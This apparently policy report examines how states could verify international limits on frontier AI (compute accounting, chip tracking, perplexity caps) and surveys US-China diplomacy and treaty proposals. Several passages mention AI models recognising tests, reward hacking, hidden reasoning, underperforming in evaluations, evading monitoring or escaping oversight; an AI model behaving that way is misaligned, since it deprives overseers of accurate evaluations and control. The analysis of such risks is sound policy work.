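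Limiting all frontier models, commercial and military, would be easier to verify than limiting military models alone. Coe and Vaynman note in passing that the interwar powers could have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, since any vehicle would have been a violation, but that the civilian economy would have lost all the benefits of vehicles. An AI treaty involves a milder version of this tradeoff. Covering more civilian activity allows inspections to be less intrusive, but everyone gives up more profit.

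That lost profit also makes cheating more tempting. If it reduces the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 2, with the other payoffs unchanged and cheating unseen for three periods, the required d rises from 0.79 to 0.91. Governments would feel this pressure even if they trusted each other completely, because their own companies and voters would ask for the forgone products.

Inspecting AI could also expose secrets. Counting warheads does not teach an inspector how to build one, but examining a frontier model closely enough to judge what it could do might reveal how its developer trained it, and a copy of the model would be worth stealing. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the easiest limits to agree on would cover things that outsiders can already see. Large data centres fit this description because they take a long time to build and show up in satellite images. The interwar powers spent less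 on battleships, which were also slow to build and hard to hide, but went on competing in other arms. A limit on data centres could similarly push states to get more out of the computing power they already have.

Commerce gives governments one advantage over ordinary arms control, because they can answer a small breach with something milder than resuming the race. They can suspend chip sales or close their markets to the offender's AI products for a few months, much as trading partners retaliate with tariffs. But the United States already restricts advanced chip sales to China, so it has less to withdraw. It could instead offer to relax those restrictions in return for compliance, though the extra chips would let China do more if it cheated.

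## How could states check that others keep to a limit on AI?

An agreement between rivals is easier to keep if each can quickly catch the other cheating, so a limit on AI has to apply to something inspectors can measure. Most existing thresholds use training compute, which depends on chips that people can count. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring the model itself. Doing so would come closer to what people worry about, but a rival state can't observe the model from outside.

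### From chips to operations

States can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice (their utilisation), and the time they run. Chips rarely come near their top speed, because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Each can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, and a utilisation of 40% is realistic. In one day (86,400 seconds), the developer gets

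20,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁴ operations.

The run passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a week, and the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's and New York's laws after about 64 days.

An inspector who can count the chips but can't see how heavily they are being used has to allow for full utilisation, at which the same chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 26 days. The time also depends on what counts as an operation, because a B200 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A treaty would have to settle this in advance. Either way, inspectors who visit twice a year might arrive months after a run has finished, when the state already has the model.

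### When less compute is enough

Some of the most capable models already fall below the American thresholds. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's recent disclosures, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

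Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. A cap on the size of a single training run does not limit either use. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the stages of training also differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, so two models with the same total compute can differ in ability.

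One response is to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has been asking since June 2026. Another is to limit all the compute that companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they would exempt some safety research and some work on products. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. Their limit would cover much more than a cap on single runs, but a foreign inspector would have to know the purpose of a rival's experiments to apply it.

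### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

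Their yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested it a week earlier. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss L is the average of −ln p over the text, and its perplexity is e^L. For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then L is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers from going below a certain value.

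Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity takes account of better algorithms. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking personally, thought perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Pachocki also values perplexity because ordinary tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and because developers can measure it after pretraining, before later stages that may be riskier.

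But the score depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens. Anthropic measured a loss of 0.237 for its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI measured 0.761 for its GPT-6.2 Astra, but because the companies measured separately, these figures do not show that Fable predicts text better. States would need to agree on a standard test that uses text neither side's models had seen in training.

Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), according to 机器之心, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests,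 while o3 scored 149. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

His second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look worse on tests of the finished model, it would have to sell a worse product or deceive its evaluators. His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the one with the strongest pretraining, Fable 5.2, had the best score for misaligned behaviour (2.67, where lower is better), and the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst (3.19). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in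 a test. He accepts that stronger pretraining might also let models do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor.

The first objection is the most convincing because it uses OpenAI's own losses. The third relies on four models and an audit that the best of them may have detected.

Even so, a perplexity cap might slow AI considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Capability improved about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as it did among the most capable of these models. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a year's progress would take nearly two years under a cap. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 35% to 75% of the original speed. Companies under a cap would also probably put more effort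 into other ways of improving a model.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including tests of whether it can evade monitoring. He would also track how much AI speeds up AI research. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could collect all this information.

Testing a rival's models is harder. The inspectors have to be sure they are testing the model actually in use, and neither side wants to reveal its secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe secure hardware that could compute a short code from a model's parameters. If the code is the same during testing and in use, so is the model, and the inspectors never need to see the parameters. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to four years to develop. But matching codes can't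 show whether the model performed as well as it could in the tests, and they think proving that may be impossible for sufficiently advanced AI.

### Finding the chips

Compute limits avoid much of this difficulty because inspectors can start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart consider how the United States and China might check each other, assuming both want an agreement but either might secretly spend billions of dollars on breaking it. The table gives their November 2024 estimates of development time.

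| Measure | What it can show | What a state has to open up | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips, and where | Production and sales records | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Construction of large data centres | Nothing | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether declared chips are present | Data centres | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Whether chips enter or leave | Data centre entrances, continuously | Under 2 years |
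| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Chips' network connections | 2–4 years |
| Limits on network connections | That groups of chips cannot train a large model together | Networking equipment, but not code | Under 1 year |
| Secure devices on or beside chips | What the chips are doing | The chips, and possibly their memory | 2–5 years |
| Repeating parts of declared work | Whether the work took place as declared | Code and models, in a facility both sides trust | 1–5 years |
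| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that someone knows about | Staff | Under 1 year |

A registry would work best for new chips, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to its data centre. Millions of AI chips already exist, however, and nobody has tracked them centrally. Manufacturers' sales records would help find many of them, but a missing chip is hard to trace because it looks like any other computer part from a distance.

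Satellites can photograph sites without a state's permission, but the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and sometimes don't show whether an industrial building is a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think a search for secret sites might work if only those with more than 50,000 chips mattered. But the 20,000 chips in the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips, and use intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites.

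Inspectors need not count every chip at a site. If 1% of a site's 20,000 declared chips were missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of revealing it. Between visits, cameras and guarded entrances could show whether anyone had moved or replaced chips, much as inspectors watched missile factories under the INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart advise building AI data centres away from military bases and ordinary computing to make inspections less risky for the host. That would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, though a military that uses AI heavily may not want to keep its own chips at sites open to foreign inspectors.

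### Knowing what the chips are doing

Inspectors with a complete count of a state's chips would know how much it could compute, but not what it was computing. Scher and Thiergart's solution is for the operator of a data centre to account for its chip-hours and show that too few are left over for a forbidden run.

In the earlier example, 20,000 chips running for a year provide about 175 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation uses about 31 million. To rule out a hidden run of that size, the operator has to account for at least 82% of its chip-hours, or 93% if inspectors allow for full utilisation. For a country with a million such chips, the figure is above 99%. If the limit were lowered to 10²⁵, the operator of the 20,000 chips would have to account for 98% at 40% utilisation. Lowering a limit to keep up with better algorithms therefore makes it harder to verify.

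Even an honest developer can declare fewer operations than its chips performed, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer might declare 10²⁵ operations for a run in which its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to know how much repetition is normal.

States could check declared training runs by repeating small parts of them. The operator saves copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings, and inspectors rerun the training from one copy and confirm that it produces the next. This provides strong evidence, but inspectors need access to the code and the model itself, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The two sides would also need a computing facility that both trusted not to leak.

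Network limits reveal much less. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Using a finished model to answer questions requires little communication between groups, because only text has to pass in and out. But training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. If each group can send 10 megabytes a second, enough for roughly two million words, a single full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than two days, at two bytes per correction. Training normally takes many thousands of exchanges.

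This may be the best option if states need verification soon, because it uses existing technology and inspectors don't have to read any code. But it could prevent legitimate uses that move more data, such as making video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication. Power readings could add some evidence. They are easier to interpret if inspectors have first recorded the chips' power use while watching them do permitted work.

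In the longer run, states could attach a secure processor to each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report what the chip was doing or restrict it, and could support shutdown keys that several states hold jointly. Scher and Thiergart think a simple version that reports only a chip's location would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years. Each side would also have to be satisfied that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design, which could take longer than the engineering.

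### People who know

A secret programme needs staff, and only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips. An agreement could let inspectors interview these people in neutral countries, and could guarantee asylum to anyone who reports a violation. They might reveal things no sensor would detect, such as a new training method that needs very little compute.

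However, nobody can predict when someone will come forward. The scientist who exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected 17 years after the ban on such weapons opened for signature. A well-protected reporting channel might shorten such delays, but employees under close surveillance would still take a great risk by using it.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they needed to begin very soon, because inspectors can make up for missing technology with greater access. If inspectors may read all the code on a site, for instance, they don't need secure processors. An agreement would therefore be most intrusive in its first years, before the two sides had a record of compliance to reassure them. Waiting for less intrusive tools is also risky, because a superintelligent AI might be built in the meantime, and Scher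 and Thiergart doubt that the methods they describe would withstand one that tried to defeat them. The tools also might not get built while states wait. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking for them in July 2026, 20 months after Scher and Thiergart urged states to start early.

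## Can states with different values commit to the same limits?

Rival governments must agree on a limit before inspectors can check it, and two differences between countries may prevent agreement. Governments may disagree about what AI is for and so never settle on a common rule. Their political systems may also restrain leaders to different degrees, which makes one country's promises look less reliable than another's. The United States and China differ in both respects. Careful drafting may help governments with different values agree on a rule, but it cannot make their leaders answerable to anyone at home.

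### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued that judges who disagree about basic principles can still decide cases together, because people can often accept the same rule for different reasons and leave those reasons unstated. One supporter of a law protecting endangered species may believe that humans have duties to nature, while another hopes that rare plants will yield new medicines. If they first had to settle who was right, they might never pass the law. Sunstein also thought that leaving principles unstated is kinder to the losing side, which isn't told that its deepest beliefs are mistaken.

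Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). To reconcile researchers worried about harms AI already causes with those worried about more distant dangers, they proposed that both groups work together on policies each had its own reasons to want. States are a harder case because, unlike researchers, they arm themselves against each other. But in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that countries can agree on practical questions without sharing abstract values.

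The unstated reasons still matter, because they affect what each side does when circumstances change. Suppose the United States accepts a cap on training compute because it fears losing control of advanced AI, and China accepts it because it fears falling further behind. Once China catches up, it loses its reason for accepting the cap, even though the treaty hasn't changed. The philosopher John Rawls called an arrangement like this a modus vivendi, which lasts only while the interests and balance of power behind it last.

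### From nuclear launches to censorship

Human control of nuclear weapons is a limit that states can agree on without sharing a political philosophy. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States reserves the decision for an elected president, while the Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding the army itself, and neither would want a machine to take over that power. Each country is also safer if the other keeps the rule, since a false alarm on either side could destroy cities in both countries. Nor do companies have a commercial reason to push for automated launches.

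Even here, the two sides could read the rule differently because they have different reasons for it. Imagine an AI system that detects an apparent attack, draws up a response and gives the president four minutes to approve it. The system complies if the rule is meant to keep authority with the leader, since he gives the order, but it may not if the rule is meant to prevent war by mistake. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders also has some reason to automate. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers still had to take part.

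On surveillance and speech, governments disagree about the rule itself, not just the reasons for it. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites people to subvert state power. An American law with the same requirements would violate the First Amendment. The EU restricts police use of live facial recognition, which Chinese police use widely. Because one government wants to forbid what the other requires or relies on, they can't solve this by keeping quiet about their reasons and can only leave the subject out of the treaty.

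Limits on developing frontier models fall in between. No government wants an AI that it cannot control, and governments can cap compute without discussing censorship. But an equal cap preserves the leading country's advantage, so the country that is behind may see the cap as a way to keep it behind. Two democracies could have the same dispute, because it is about power rather than values.

### Do voters make promises more credible?

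Many political scientists have argued that democracies make more believable promises because voters can punish leaders who break them. Survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007 provide some evidence for this: Americans thought worse of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had never made the threat. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies became more likely to break their alliance commitments when a leader with a different base of support took over, while in democracies such a change made little difference.

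Jessica Weeks (2008) questioned the contrast between democracies and autocracies in *Autocratic Audience Costs*. She argued that a leader without voters can still suffer for backing down if insiders can remove him, would disapprove of his retreat, and are visible enough for foreigners to take their power into account. Soviet leaders ousted Khrushchev in 1964, two years after he withdrew missiles from Cuba, and his handling of that crisis was among their complaints. Weeks found that countries resisted military threats from democracies about as often as threats from most autocracies, including those governed by a party. They resisted more often when the threat came from a personal dictatorship or an unstable new regime.

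China is hard to place on this scale. A party governs the country, but China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018 and Xi has since filled the top leadership with his allies, so fewer people may now be able to punish him.

These studies also concern threats and alliances, which differ from promises to hold back. A leader who retreats from a threat looks weak, but one who abandons a limit on AI can claim to be making the country stronger. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* that Americans punish a president less for retreating if he says that new information changed his mind. A president who wanted to drop a limit on AI could always cite new information as the reason.

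Treaties can also let a government bind its successors. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), Andrew Moravcsik studied how governments negotiated the European Convention on Human Rights in 1949 and 1950. Britain and several other long-established democracies opposed giving a European court compulsory powers, while newer democracies such as Italy and West Germany supported it. Moravcsik argues that a government accepts an international court when it fears its own successors more than it minds the interference. Italian democrats, unlike the British, had good reason to fear that their democracy might not last.

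Greece shows how far this kind of binding can go. After army officers seized power there in 1967, several other parties to the European Convention on Human Rights brought a case against the new regime. It left the Council of Europe in 1969 to avoid expulsion, and Greece rejoined in 1974 after democracy was restored. The convention had not prevented the coup, but it made what followed more damaging to Greece diplomatically. By Moravcsik's reasoning, the government most willing to sign a strict AI treaty would be one that expected a reckless successor. But that government might soon lose office, and its successor would have a strong reason to withdraw from the treaty.

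Elections have led countries to abandon several international commitments. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change under a Liberal government in 2002, then announced its withdrawal in December 2011, seven months after the Conservatives won a majority. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice, and both departures followed a change of party in the White House. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The leaders who withdrew had all opposed the agreements before taking office, so their supporters were unlikely to punish them for leaving.

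Presidents have left international agreements whether or not the Senate approved them. President Obama never submitted the Paris agreement or the Iran deal to the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes and therefore usually some support from both parties. The Senate did approve the ABM and INF treaties, but presidents left those too, without asking for its consent. A foreign government deciding whether to rely on an American promise should probably pay less attention to its legal form than to whether the opposition also supports it. Elections are less likely to undo a Chinese promise, but there is a greater risk that one leader will change his mind.

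### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this seventh and refers to the technology as AI throughout. But according to the White House's version, reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two sides had also agreed to call it "super intelligence". It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

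CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Such a channel is useful when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding, but it does not require either of them to refrain from anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement and reports Xi saying only that the two countries "should" ensure that AI always remains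 under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding that covers major military strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. None of these accounts quotes a written text.

These versions differ greatly. A rule for every military decision that uses AI would cover a small drone that picks its own target, while a rule for major strikes would probably allow it. Without a published text, each government can later remember the version it prefers, and its successors will inherit no definite commitment. The 2024 nuclear statement at least appeared in both governments' accounts. It also covered a decision that neither country wanted to automate. Both are investing heavily in other kinds of military AI, which may explain why they have been vaguer about those.

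### Exemptions for armies

If different values were the main obstacle, countries with similar values should be able to agree on a lot. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. The convention is a test of this idea because most of the countries that negotiated it were democracies and China took no part.

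Parties to the convention must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the negotiators excluded national defence entirely, and parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. Most research is exempt until a system is available for use. Each party can apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or choose other measures to the same end. Parties must report on what they have done, but the convention created no court to enforce it, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

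The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, did not divide democracies from autocracies either. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort, and that by campaigners' count 98 states supported a binding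 agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the proposal shrank. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, supporters offered to accept "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m., the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions. A group of experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will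 then decide whether to make it binding.

At the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, a state's military interests were a better guide to its position than its political system. Russia and the United States have very different political systems, but both develop these weapons, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both want fewer restrictions on doing so. Many of the countries that wanted a treaty would have had less to give up.

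Since 2023 Xi has called for an international framework for AI based on "broad consensus". The initiative he launched that year also urges countries to respect each other's sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. Such a framework would give China a part in writing the rules, which it did not have in the Council of Europe, and would probably leave surveillance and censorship to each government. The demand is reasonable for frontier AI, since China is unlikely to accept limits written without it. But if "consensus" means that every state must accept every word, the result may be as weak as the one in Geneva. States that want stricter limits can negotiate separately, as they did over landmines, though the countries whose restraint matters most may then stay out.

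### Can a pact work without trust?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the two governments will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, but argues that they need only agree on preventing catastrophe. Neither benefits if an AI system starts copying itself, escapes oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which development work each would slow or pause if those signs appeared. The signs might include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual rise in compute use. She thinks verification could never be perfect, but could make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side would do better to comply.

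Governments may find this plan easier to accept than a permanent limit on the speed of development, because its restriction might never apply. They may be especially willing to agree before they know who would be ahead if it did.

The difficulty is likely to come when the signs appear, because AI may by then be improving very quickly and whoever is in the lead will seem to have the most to lose by stopping. The two governments will also have to agree that the signs have appeared. Outsiders can see some growth in computing power, but few people outside the companies know what share of the research AI does. OpenAI still had not confirmed whether the Hugging Face incident crossed its own threshold for pausing, and a government in a race would have even more reason to delay saying whether the signs had appeared.

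Wagman's list of shared dangers also includes catastrophic cyber harm, where the common interest is weaker. Both governments fear that AI models will be used to attack their own power grids and banks, but both also want to be able to use the same models to break into the other's networks. Losing control of an AI system altogether is a better subject for a first agreement, because neither government could use such a loss of control against its rival.

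Before turning to AI, Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force offers some support for her view. The United States and China both belong to it. Its standards are not a treaty, but many governments work hard to meet them because it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of those countries. However, this pressure works best on countries that depend on foreign banks. In 2023 the members suspended Russia over its war in Ukraine but did not grant Ukraine's request to blacklist it. An AI pact would have to penalise the United States and China, which are harder to punish than Russia.

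Wagman is probably right that the two governments do not have to trust each other's intentions. They would still need to trust the inspections, and each would have to believe that the other would act on an inconvenient warning.

### When declarations lose their value

Because governments find it hard to agree on binding limits, they often issue declarations instead. Sunstein noticed that people can agree on a general principle while disagreeing about what it requires. "Human control" is such a principle, and almost any government can endorse it, including one building weapons that choose their own targets.

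Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that such declarations can do harm. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which 28 governments signed, led to others, including one in New Delhi in early 2026 that attracted 88 countries and international organisations. None of these created a way to enforce what it promised. Floridi compares this to printing money without producing more goods. Each new declaration has less influence than the one before, and because people struggle to tell serious declarations from empty ones, they begin to discount them all. Declarations can also reduce pressure for real regulation by making people feel protected.

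He does not reject non-binding agreements in general, since Europe's data protection law and its AI Act both grew out of earlier principles. He suggests four signs that an agreement might lead to something firmer: an expiry date or review, preparation for a binding agreement on a stated timetable, specific duties for identifiable parties, and some required monitoring or reporting. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons has one of these, because it is clear who must keep humans in control. The agreement Bessent described has at most the same one, and even the duty is uncertain without a published text. The Geneva mandate does somewhat better because it has a deadline and a group responsible for the draft, but states have not agreed that the result will be binding.

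Floridi offers little direct evidence that declarations have lost influence, and it may be too early to tell. He acknowledges that the nuclear regime took decades to develop after 1945, though he thinks AI is changing too fast for governments to take that long again. He says evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely would prove him wrong. A binding protocol on autonomous weapons when the Geneva mandate ends in 2028 would count against him.

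## Which international agreements on AI have been proposed, and how would each bind its members?

Researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements that go much further than the declarations governments have signed. The drafts forbid different things, but it is more useful to compare what would happen to a member that broke the limit, who would impose the penalty, and whether they would still want to when the time came. Punishments can be time-inconsistent too, since a government may sincerely threaten to stop trading with a violator but later prefer to keep trading.

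### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while leaving existing systems in use.

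Their draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need prior approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. The 20,000-chip data centre described earlier would reach the upper limit in about 15 hours, and 50 to 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

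The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in five years would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Members would ban work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. They would also ban publishing or teaching this research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

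Scher and colleagues' draft leaves existing models in use, partly because those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption has weakened since 2025. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's internal code, so existing models may be able to do a large share of AI research. If they can, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than watching for new training runs.

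An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, including on surprise inspections and findings that a member has broken the agreement. Either country could therefore block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its own territory, or a finding against itself. Other members would have no such veto, and the United States and China could amend the agreement without those members' consent.

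Formal penalties would thus work mainly against countries other than the United States and China. If one of those two broke the agreement, the draft relies on the other to respond on its own. Each would gather its own intelligence and could impose sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. A member that withdrew would first have to give up its large chip clusters, and would remain open to attack.

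After a small breach, the United States might no longer want to bomb a Chinese data centre. Suppose a president thinks the breach has a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, while bombing has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war about as bad. Bombing would be the more dangerous choice, even if it were certain to stop the project. If the chance of catastrophe rose to 20%, bombing would be safer, but by then the model might be finished and copied elsewhere. A country could exploit this by exceeding the limit in steps too small to seem worth a war.

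Scher and colleagues accept that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement in 2025 and sketch one hypothetical six-stage path to it. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels, exchange confidential reports and announce large training runs in advance. They would then negotiate limits and test verification methods on each other before the full agreement took effect. The last two stages would be solving the safety problems and building superintelligence safely.

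The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage. Starting small lets each side learn how the other behaves while little is at stake. But the early stages are shallow in Downs's sense, meaning they require little that states would not do anyway, so a good record in them would prove little about whether states would comply with more demanding stages.

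### A ban on superintelligence itself

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban. If a country outside the agreement tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence sharing.

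The article does not explain what would happen to a member that cheated. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. If every government believed this, a ban would need little enforcement. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence would have a strong reason to cheat.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI development above a compute threshold, with an agency to enforce the ban to be negotiated later. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) added a lower threshold, above which a regulator would have to review each project. Only a secure multinational laboratory could work above the higher threshold.

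A broad coalition supports the idea. Those who called for a prohibition in autumn 2025 included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. According to Miotti, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have since called for binding limits. But people who agree that nobody should build superintelligence can still disagree about which models to forbid now.

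Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argued in the Persuasion article *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that no clear test separates superintelligence from current AI, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research. He also objected that a large data centre might be processing shopping orders or streaming films rather than developing AI.

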